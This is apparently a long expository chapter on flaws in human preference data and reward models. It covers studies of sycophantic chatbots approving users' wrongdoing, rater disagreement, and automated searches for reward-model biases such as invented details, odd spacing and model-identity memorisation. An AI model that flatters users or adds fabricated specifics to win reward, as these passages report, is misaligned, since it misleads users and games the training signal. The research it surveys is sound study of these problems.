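If a rater prefers an answer that is confidently wrong, telling them the truth would probably change their choice. Flattery is a harder case, because people may still like it even when nobody has misled them about the facts. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model towards human preferences can make it more sycophantic at the expense of truth, but it mostly studied agreement with explicit claims, such as a wrong answer to a factual question.

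In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how often language models approve of the user's conduct. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They chose only posts where the verdict had gone against the poster, but the models still approved of the poster's conduct in 51% of cases on average. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Reddit user with the top-voted reply explained that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

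Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those who received approval felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the same adviser.

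If the rater's choice is the standard, flattery is therefore a sign of quality. Raters do prefer it, but moderately, which fits the preference datasets described earlier, where choices lean slightly towards answers that validate the user.

An informed judge might not share this preference for flattering chatbots. Participants often described these chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". If they valued a reply because they thought it was impartial, their preference rested on a mistake. Someone who knew that the chatbot expresses approval of almost everyone would value that approval less. But a person who has had a bad day may knowingly want comfort, and that preference doesn't rest on a mistake.

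Factual correctness rarely settles whether flattery is a fault, because a remark like "You did what's right for you" is hard to check. The case against flattery rests mainly on the user's longer-term interest, for which the evidence is indirect. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions just after they read a reply or finished a chat, and did not follow their relationships afterwards. In the imagined disputes, forum users had already judged the person to be at fault, so refusing to apologise was plausibly a mistake. Nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have been right to stand firm.

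The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so.

One of the experiments also varied the style of the reply. A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from what the reply endorsed. Removing compliments and friendly phrases from the training data would probably leave most of the problem in place.

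### When people want different things

In the cases so far, the rater might have been mistaken or short-sighted, but often people need different answers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests reward models on this. For each of 1,097 prompts, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a language model then wrote a more specific request that made that answer the right one. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for the precise legal meaning, while a long, chatty one suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

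Whether brevity counts as quality therefore depends on the request, even when the four answers are the same. The best of 24 reward models scored the wanted answer highest in 49% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Another model that did almost as well ranked the four answers in the same order across three phrasings of a request only 58% of the time. Language models wrote both the requests and the answers, so real users might not always agree about which answer fits. Still, a reward model that favours one style whatever the request has learned something wrong, even if most users like that style.

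In RMGAP, the request makes the preference clear, but sometimes people disagree about the same answers to the same prompt. In a small test for *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people, one of them the paper's first author, chose between a formatted and a plain version of each of 30 answers. The two versions had equivalent content. The two people agreed on 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance, while four of five language models acting as judges almost always chose the formatted version. Readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to find scientific texts clearer after a language model had rewritten them, but disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy.

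Expertise does not remove such disagreements. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales together, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and correctness. Their agreement was measured with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

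Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of a chatbot. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it enough if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. That colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the stricter psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. The two clinicians therefore disagreed about whether a good answer needs a sentence like "I'm an AI, not a professional". Both positions are defensible, so further training in how to use the scale might not make the two agree.

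The intraclass correlation in this study counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, but preference pairs record only which answer is better. If one psychiatrist marks every answer two points lower than another, the two would still prefer the same answer in every pair. Low agreement on scores therefore doesn't measure how often the three would have disagreed about a pair. Each psychiatrist also rated each answer only once, so the study didn't measure how consistent any of them was with themselves.

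Other clinicians have agreed much better on a narrower task. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of simulated conversations using detailed criteria, such as whether the chatbot checked if the user was having suicidal thoughts. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Jafari and colleagues used a different measure, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same criteria, reports that narrower questions helped bring language-model judges into similar agreement with clinicians. A narrow question leaves less room for a rater's own philosophy of care, but whoever wrote the criteria has then already decided much of what counts as quality.

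Ordinary preference training also settles such disagreements, and usually nobody decides how. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answers with a disclaimer and 40% prefer them without. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% chance of winning corresponds to a gap in score of

$$r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41.$$

As described earlier, the ideal trained policy reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{\beta r}$, so a larger $\beta$ exaggerates the gap more. If the starting model used the disclaimer half the time and $\beta = 10$, the trained policy would include it $e^{10 \times 0.405} \approx 58$ times as often as it left it out. Around 98% of answers would then have a disclaimer that four in ten raters would rather not see. These disclaimers would come from a real majority preference that training exaggerated, though an analyst who noticed them later might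 call them a spurious habit.

### Qualities that people cannot put into words

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution about treating a feature as spurious just because nobody can say why it would make an answer better. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had judged in the ordinary course of things, including short stories with upvotes, academic papers that won prizes, and code that maintainers accepted or rejected. For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared two ways of predicting which texts people favoured.

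One model saw only how each text scored on a set of criteria. Some criteria were computer programs, such as a check on whether code passes its tests. Others were written descriptions, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model applied to the text. The other model, which the researchers call the full model, could also learn directly from the texts and the judgements. The researchers measured both by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5. The *articulability gap* is the full model's advantage:

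$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}}.$$

To compare tasks, they also calculated how much of the predictable preference the criteria captured:

$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For upvotes on stories in a Reddit writing forum, the criteria reached an AUC of 0.665 and the full model reached 0.792. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165/0.292, or 57%. The other 43% is preference that the full model could predict and the criteria could not. The researchers estimated this gap at 34 to 43% of the shared preference after allowing for undiscovered criteria and for features they judged spurious. The gap was also large in academic peer review, but in coding, mathematics, journalism and law the criteria typically captured at least 85% of the predictable preference.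 Surprisingly, they also captured about 85% for upvotes on jokes.

The researchers increased the number of criteria for the story task from 8 to 144, which raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665. They estimated that an endless search would reach only 0.668, so missing criteria probably don't explain most of the remaining error. Better wording of the criteria and stronger language models to apply them would also have added little. Two people who read texts with large gaps often found clear writing, a twist, or an unusual idea. They could name these qualities but often struggled to explain them further.

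This does not prove that the gap consists of quality. Spangher and colleagues do not claim to have measured human tacit knowledge, and some of the gap may come from misleading cues that their checks missed. "Articulable" also means that a language model could apply the criterion, which is not quite the same as a person being able to explain it. Finally, the full model predicts what people chose. There is a strong case for judging a short story by the choices of many readers, but for medical advice, such choices would leave open whether the unexplained part was good judgement or a shared weakness for a confident tone.

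Still, treating everything outside the written criteria as spurious can discard qualities that readers value. Given a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model favoured a master-and-apprentice scene, half of it dialogue, that built tension and resolved it. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a more distinctive voice. No readers voted on that pair. But when the two models picked different winners among human-written stories with recorded upvotes, the full model's pick was the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria-based model's.

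## Finding candidate artifacts

Written criteria can miss misleading cues as easily as they miss real qualities, because researchers can only test for cues they have thought of. Length, bullet points and flattery are easy to think of, but one leading reward model often prefers answers with three spaces between every two words, which few people would check for.

Four recent methods search for candidates automatically and use language models to describe the features. Three look for features that correlate with the labels in preference data, whether or not any model has learned to use them. The fourth looks for features that raise the scores of a trained reward model. These features may or may not come from a pattern in the model's training data.

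### Breaking down the difference between two answers

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers first and uses the labels only at the end. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other captures how the two answers in a pair differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

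To make the record readable, the researchers train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that has to rebuild each record from a few components, called features. It has 32 features and uses about four for any one pair. Because of this limit, each feature tends to represent one recognisable difference between the answers, such as emojis or a refusal. The feature's sign shows which answer has more of that trait.

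A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers differ. To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features per dataset passed.

The labels come in at the last step. For each feature $j$, a regression estimates

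$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's value for the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are numbers fitted to the data. The word count is there so that a feature doesn't get credit just for appearing in longer answers.

The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, even before anyone has labelled a pair. If both answers in every pair share a feature, the labels can't show whether people like it. In two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people got the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 models and differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer at all. Community Alignment's answers come from a single model that was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they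 recommend luxury or budget options.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths questions. The table shows one or two of the larger or more informative effects from each dataset. The last column gives the change in a response's predicted chance of winning, in percentage points, when both responses are the same length.

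| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
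| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Gives a short, minimal reply | −34 |

The preferences in these datasets sometimes conflict. Flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF, so developers who pool these datasets, as they often do, train on contradictory labels.

The result for sustainability probably reflects raters rejecting answers that strayed from the question. In one pair, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer opened by saying that sustainability should come first. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, because three quarters of the Community Alignment raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of the environment, including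 in answers to people who asked about it.

### Votes against refusals

The strongest effect in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, was voters' dislike of refusals. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found one model declining a toxic or sexual request and the other fulfilling it. Voters almost always chose the model that complied.

To test how these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of those pairs. They trained one reward model on the original votes and others on the altered ones, then tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which guessing gets 25% of the answers right. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so it had learned to prefer the wrong answers. Reversing 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%, which is still poor. Accuracy on the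 other subjects changed by no more than the margin of error.

Arena also uses its votes to rank the models. After the same relabelling, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The experiment is good evidence that this feature picks out pairs that matter, but not that the voters were wrong, which depends on the standard of quality. One prompt asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who is heavily implied to have eaten the other passengers. One model declined and the other wrote the scene. A developer might reasonably want a chatbot to decline, but a reader who enjoys black comedy had an equally clear reason to vote for the scene.

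### Asking a language model to explain the labels

A simpler approach is to show a language model some labelled pairs and ask why the winners won. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do this systematically. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them:

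$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with } |c| \le n.$$

Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels and $p_M(c)$ for the labels a language model $M$ gives when it follows the constitution $c$, which has at most $n$ principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match.

The algorithm approximates this in five steps. A language model takes one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to each pair, either picking an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant. The algorithm ranks the principles by how many labels they match minus how many they contradict, and keeps the top few.

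A language model might propose only principles that match its existing preferences. To test for this, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a dataset of ordinary human preferences, so that the labels usually favored the worse answer. GPT-4o, asked only to pick the better answer, matched 27% of the reversed labels. With a constitution extracted from 65 of the reversed pairs, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on unseen pairs. The method can therefore find preferences that differ from the language model's own, though it reproduces them imperfectly.

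To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand the ones that looked like potential problems, and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. One principle was to select the response that "emphasizes neutrality over providing information". In PRISM it was relevant to 46.2% of the pairs and matched 58.0% of the labels on those pairs. In Chatbot Arena it was relevant to only 10.2% of the pairs and matched 40.8% of their labels, so the more neutral answer usually lost.

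PRISM steered people towards contentious subjects, where neutrality is more often appropriate, so we can't conclude that its raters like evasive answers and Arena's voters don't. The sparse autoencoder also separated two things that this principle combines. In PRISM, a neutral and formal tone raised the win rate by 9 points, while declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic lowered it by 14. PRISM's raters seem to have wanted balanced answers that still engaged with the topic.

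The wording of a principle can also make a preference sound worse than it is. Selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.7% of the relevant labels in PRISM and 57.1% in Chatbot Arena. But the language model judged this principle relevant to 97% of the pairs in each dataset. Overlong answers are unlikely to be that common, so the model was probably just picking the longer answer. Selecting the response that "contains redundant information" matched only 35.1% and 39.7% of the relevant labels, although on far fewer pairs. People in both datasets tended to choose longer answers and reject repetitive ones, which doesn't seem like much of a bias.

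### Writing each suspicion as a small program

A language model may apply a vague principle inconsistently across thousands of pairs. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having the model write a test for each suspected artifact as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for more than 300 words. The model proposes these tests after seeing examples without their labels. A second model checks that each test matches its description and sends faulty ones back for repair.

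UNMASK then runs the tests on the whole dataset. It keeps a test if the result is associated with the label in one part of the data, after correcting for the number of tests tried, and again in a held-out part. It measures association with the *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a label when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association, and UNMASK requires at least 1.5.

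The method was designed for text classifiers, but Ravuru and Srivastava also tried it on the six parts of RewardBench 2. These are some of the patterns that survived.

| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Losing | 6.4 |
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a prompt about personal information | Winning | 161 |
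| Maths | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Winning | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Winning | 2.8 |
| Ties | Names of Harry Potter's school houses | Winning | 3.6 |
| Precise instruction following | None of 95 candidates survived | | |

The paper describes these results as recovering known biases of reward models, but that claim is too strong, because the analysis didn't involve a reward model. The patterns are in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for testing reward models, and a reward model could use them to score well for the wrong reasons. An opening phrase that correlates with correct maths answers is a weakness in the benchmark even if no reward model relies on it. The Harry Potter pattern presumably comes from one or two questions about the books.

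### Searching a trained reward model

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, skip the preference data and question the reward model directly. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model likes it and a language model acting as judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, does not. For a feature $F$, they compare two versions of the same answer, $y_1$ with the feature and $y_0$ without it, and require

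$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\big] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(F) < 0.5,$$

where $r$ is the reward and $J(F)$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half.

The search begins with 20 topics, such as requests for a model's opinion on politics. For each topic, language models write prompts and answers, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model is given the scored answers and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. The researchers don't tell this model that they are looking for biases, to keep it from just listing well-known ones. A rewriting model then adds each feature to some answers and removes it from others, changing as little else as possible. The researchers keep the most promising features, ask a language model for variations on them, and test again. After several rounds, they check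 the remaining features on new prompts, using three different rewriting models.

This process found triple spaces almost by accident. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model generated the hypothesis that spelling errors might raise the reward. They did not, and the next variation, doubled words, did even worse. Both ideas were kept as candidates anyway, and the variation after that, extra space between words, did raise the reward. Triple spaces also raised it, by 0.41 on average in that round. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size gives the badly spaced answer a 60% chance of being preferred, but the judge preferred it 3% of the time.

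The reward model also favoured answers with a short quotation from a named official when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. The researchers suspected a broader problem, so they defined their own version of the feature as adding specific, believable, invented details. This raised the reward by 2.52 on average, and a gap of that size corresponds to a 93% chance that the reward model prefers the answer with the added details. The judge preferred that answer in only 16% of comparisons.

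The reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidate artifacts for it, and 10 of them held up on a final set of prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

### Estimating what a search has missed

One way to estimate how much a list of candidates misses is to compare it with a model that can use anything in the text. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the same labels and calculated what share of its predictive power the readable features reached, in the same way as the articulated share described earlier. The share averaged 67% over five datasets, ranging from 93% for Chatbot Arena to 30% for HH-RLHF. The search of HH-RLHF therefore missed most of what drives its labels. Some of what it missed may be real quality, since embeddings are poor at capturing whether an answer is correct.

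Even when the share is high, rare features can go unnoticed. Allowing 128 features instead of 32 for Community Alignment raised the number of distinct, readable ones from 24 to 72. Across the datasets, the larger number did not improve predictions. But a cue that appears in one pair in a thousand hardly affects average accuracy, and a policy can still learn to use it in every answer.

Another approach is to plant a bias and see whether the search finds it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy raised a reward model's score for answers with one of three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, or lists. They lowered the score for the same feature in a copy of the model that served as the judge, and added random noise to both models' scores. The language model that proposes candidates often identified the planted feature even when the noise nearly hid the bias.

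This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the scores contained almost no trace of the bias, the language model must have proposed the feature partly because it was noticeable in the answers. Openings, headings and lists are obvious features to suggest. Success depended much more on how common the feature was, and was highest when a fair number of answers had it and a fair number did not. A feature absent from the sampled answers can only be found later, through a lucky variation, as the triple spaces were. The test also covered only the first step of the search, with ten trials per condition. In the real search, 13 of the 20 topics produced no candidates, and the researchers think some biases probably remain undiscovered.

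Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on a collection of online comments in which earlier researchers had labelled eight identity groups whose mention can mislead a toxicity classifier. Without access to those labels, UNMASK recovered six of the groups, including Muslims and black people, but missed men and women. It cannot detect anything that doesn't fit into a line of code, such as a patronising tone. The empty result for precise instruction following is therefore hard to interpret. That part of the benchmark may have no surface cue, or it may have one that the code could not express.

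Inverse Constitutional AI came closest to a planted test with 30 artificial pairs built from three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The extracted principles often came close to the rules, but each rule accounted for a third of the data, so it was hard to miss. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method is very unlikely to find every harmful bias. Movva and colleagues later compared it with their own method on five datasets, taking ten features from each method per dataset. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles also missed that Chatbot Arena voters disfavored refusals and favored formatting. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, when all the features were included in one regression, more of the principles than of Movva and colleagues' features stayed significant, so it makes sense to run both methods.

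### Why the candidates are only suspects

Responses that refuse a request tend to lose in Chatbot Arena but win in the safety part of RewardBench 2, where refusals have an odds ratio of 161, by far the largest that UNMASK found. A method that lists strong associations will list refusals in both datasets. But in RewardBench 2, declining to hand over someone's personal information is presumably the reason the answer counts as correct, so it would be a mistake to call the refusal phrase a spurious feature there.

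Ravuru and Srivastava had the same problem with film reviews. Their filter passed words such as "superb" and "excellent", which had odds ratios of around 5 for a positive review. This association is legitimate because reviewers use these words to praise films. When a language model reworded reviews to remove such words but keep the opinion, a trained classifier's predictions changed by less than one percentage point on average, so the classifier wasn't relying on the words alone.

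Two models can also learn different associations from the same data. In natural language inference, the sentence-pair task described earlier, UNMASK found ten patterns and then edited them out to see which ones two trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, used. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

An association also doesn't show what raters had in mind, though there is some evidence that the features from the sparse autoencoder reflect real reasons. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations mentioned at least one of the features active in the pair, while 33% mentioned at least one of an equal number of inactive features. But Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure any feature caused a preference, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it did.

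Searching the reward model gives better causal evidence, because it changes the answer and measures how the score changes. The evidence that the reward model should not favor the feature is weaker, because it comes from one language model's judgment and a quick check by the researchers. The ten confirmed biases include favoring brief explanations of technical terms in brackets, and advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Many readers would want both in an answer. Statistics on existing labels can shorten such a list, but someone has to show people the answer with and without the explanations in brackets to find out whether they improve it.

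## What statistics on existing labels can show

Showing people new answers costs money, and the labels already exist, so analysts often try to settle the question by studying the labels more closely. An invented example shows how far that can go. Suppose that stating a useful fact always takes 20 words, and that the answers in a dataset contain nothing but useful facts. Let $f$ be the number of facts in an answer and $w$ the number of words, and consider three reward functions:

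$$r_{\text{facts}} = 0.5f, \qquad r_{\text{words}} = 0.025w, \qquad r_{\text{penalty}} = f - 0.025w.$$

One reward function ignores length, one counts only length, and one penalises it. But every answer in this dataset has 20 words per fact ($w = 20f$), so all three equal $0.5f$. An answer with five facts in 100 words scores 2.5 and an answer with three facts in 60 words scores 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first a 73% chance of winning. The three functions give the same probabilities for every pair in the dataset, so they fit the labels equally well.

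They come apart when a policy learns to pad. The table compares five facts in 100 words with three facts in 120 words.

| Reward function | Five facts, 100 words | Three facts, 120 words | Chance that the five-fact answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 2.5 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Words only | 2.5 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Facts with a length penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 92% |

We therefore can't tell from the labels even whether length counts for or against an answer. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the same problem in practice. In three reinforcement learning tasks, learned rewards often looked close to the true reward on the training data but led to bad behaviour once a policy optimised them. Irrelevant input features made this more likely, and removing them fixed some of the problems.

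### What more data cures

More pairs of the same kind would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not rule out any of the three functions. Lamparth and colleagues note that this underdetermination does not depend on sample size, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the related point that a reward model's behaviour away from the labelled data is learned rather than observed.

In real data, length and substance rise together imperfectly, and then more data does help, at a price. In an ordinary regression on two features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

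$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, an analyst needs about five times as many pairs to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features. At 0.99, the analyst needs about 50 times as many. A few hundred padded or unusually terse answers could improve precision more than a very large number of ordinary ones.

More data does not correct for a cause that nobody recorded. If the stronger models in the pool also write longer answers, length and model strength will still be correlated in a million more pairs from the same pool.

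Some of the informative pairs cannot exist. Very short answers have little room for exclamation marks, and nobody can state twelve facts in ten words. An analyst can get around the limit on marks by counting them per hundred words, but this tests whether their density matters rather than whether one more mark matters. A regression will still produce a prediction for an impossible combination, but the prediction comes entirely from the assumed shape of the formula.

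### Predicting the label from part of the input

Even so, analysts can learn a lot about which cues are in the data. One family of tests hides part of the input and checks whether a classifier can still predict the label. These tests became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, the sentence-pair task described earlier. Researchers found that a classifier could often predict the label from the second sentence alone, even though the label is supposed to depend on how the two sentences relate. The people who wrote the second sentences had left clues. For example, they often used a negation word when they needed a contradiction.

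An analyst can give a classifier preference pairs with the prompt hidden, the words shuffled, or only the lengths of the two answers shown. If the classifier still predicts the winner, the remaining input carries information about the label. Even with the prompt hidden, the classifier may be detecting real quality, because a clear, complete answer usually beats a garbled one whatever the prompt was.

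A feature's failure to predict labels is weak evidence too, because opposite effects can cancel out. For example, jokes can make a response more appealing to users who wanted a joke and less appealing to users who wanted help with a tax form.

Shuffling the words in a response destroys arguments, pacing and punchlines but keeps length, vocabulary and punctuation. If a score for "sound reasoning" still predicts the label on shuffled text, it probably measures vocabulary or length rather than reasoning. But Spangher and colleagues, who use this test, point out that a criterion like "cites specific statutes" can legitimately predict the label after shuffling, since the names of the statutes are still there.

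### Measuring usable information

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned tests like these into measurements. They train a model to predict the label with some input $X$, train another without it, and compare how well the two do on held-out data:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the average surprisal of the label $Y$, in bits, under the best model of type $\mathcal V$ that sees no input. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the same average for the best model that sees $X$. The difference between them measures how much $X$ helps such a model predict $Y$. If the input raises the probability of the correct label from 50% to 75%, that pair contributes $\log_2(0.75/0.5)$, or about 0.58 bits, to the average. Perfect prediction of an evenly split label gives 1 bit. The difference depends on the type of model because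 it counts only information that such a model can extract.

On SNLI, a language inference dataset, the full input gave 0.969 bits of information about the label. The words shared by the two sentences gave 0.289 bits on their own, although the other words should determine how the sentences relate.

Zhang and colleagues then used T5-base, a small language model, to measure how well response length predicts the label in two preference datasets. In SHP, which takes its preferences from Reddit upvotes, the full text gave 0.117 bits of information about the label, and the difference in length alone gave 0.066. In the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose between chatbot answers, length gave 0.037 bits. Beyond the length difference, the text added 0.069 bits in SHP and 0.079 in HH-RLHF. So length predicts the label in both datasets, but the text also contains other information that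 predicts it.

To estimate how much information would remain in SHP if length did not vary, they also repeated the shorter answer until it was as long as the other, which left 0.031 bits. This is a crude way to equalise length, because the repetition shows which answer was originally shorter.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that length is "necessary" in SHP, by which they mean that some of the predictive information is available only from length. This differs from the probability of necessity, which concerns what would happen if someone shortened the answer. A long Reddit comment may get upvotes because of what it explains, so cutting its explanation would have a different effect from cutting its filler.

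Whether a given number of bits indicates a problem also depends on deciding in advance how much the feature should affect the label. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, profane words helped to predict the label but did not carry all the information about it. The researchers call this result desirable, since profanity should influence judgments of harm without settling them. Length was also useful but insufficient in SHP, and there they call it an artifact. I think most people would agree with both verdicts, but they come from knowing what profanity and length are, which the statistics don't show.

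Low values are also hard to interpret. T5-base could extract only 0.0247 bits from the whole text of UltraFeedback, so a larger model could find many cues that it missed. Non-English words gave 0.0003 bits, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the dataset is monolingual in practice. But T5-base learned mostly from English text, so the low value may reflect the model's limits as much as the dataset's content.

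### Comparing like with like

An analyst who suspects a confounder can group the data by its value, into what are called strata, and look for the correlation inside each group. Spangher and colleagues did this with very short stories from the magazine *Wigleaf*'s annual longlist, from which a guest editor picks a Top 50. A simple classifier based on word frequencies predicted the picks with an AUC of 0.721, where 0.5 is guessing. The name of the magazine that first published the story was a better predictor by itself, with an AUC of 0.793. Among stories from the same magazine, the word-based classifier's AUC fell to 0.537, barely above guessing, which means it had mostly relied on words that indicated the magazine.

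This result is clean for many purposes. However, a magazine may be prestigious because it publishes better stories, and comparing stories within each magazine cannot reveal a quality that all of its stories share.

### Which model wrote the answer

For chatbot answers, the counterpart of the magazine is the language model that wrote the text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models pick up on this even though nobody gives them the name of the writer. They trained 25 small reward models on different selections of users from PRISM, whose answers come from 21 language models. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and absent from that of the other five. For a pair with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, they calculated

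$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair seen}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair not seen}\big].$$

A high value means that a reward model gets the pair right only after training on it, so no general rule it learned from other pairs covers this one.

The researchers then fitted a separate network to predict these quantities from 84 measured features of the text and from records about the users and models. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to the predictions.

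| Group of features | Pairs seen in training | Unseen pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| How strongly the user preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Model identity ranked first in every column. On unseen pairs, the reward models did much worse when an answer from a usually unpopular model had beaten one from a popular model. On pairs from their own training data, they did only moderately worse, because they had memorised the exceptions. Length followed a similar pattern. The reward models easily predicted wins by long answers but had to memorise wins by short ones.

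The reward models ranked the 21 language models in much the same order as the users did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. So within PRISM, a recognisable style was a decent guide to what people liked, presumably because both depended on the model's ability. Style becomes a poor guide, and so a spurious feature, when a policy copies a strong model's style without having its ability.

PRISM makes it possible to control for differences in ability between models. In the first turn of a conversation the user compares different models, but in later turns both answers come from the model that won. Community Alignment uses a single model throughout. If people still prefer answers with bullet points when the same model wrote both answers, differences in ability between models cannot explain that preference. These comparisons cannot test a habit that a model shows in every answer, because both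 answers will have it.

The identity effect may not come entirely from the labels. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on, regardless of which preference data they were trained on.

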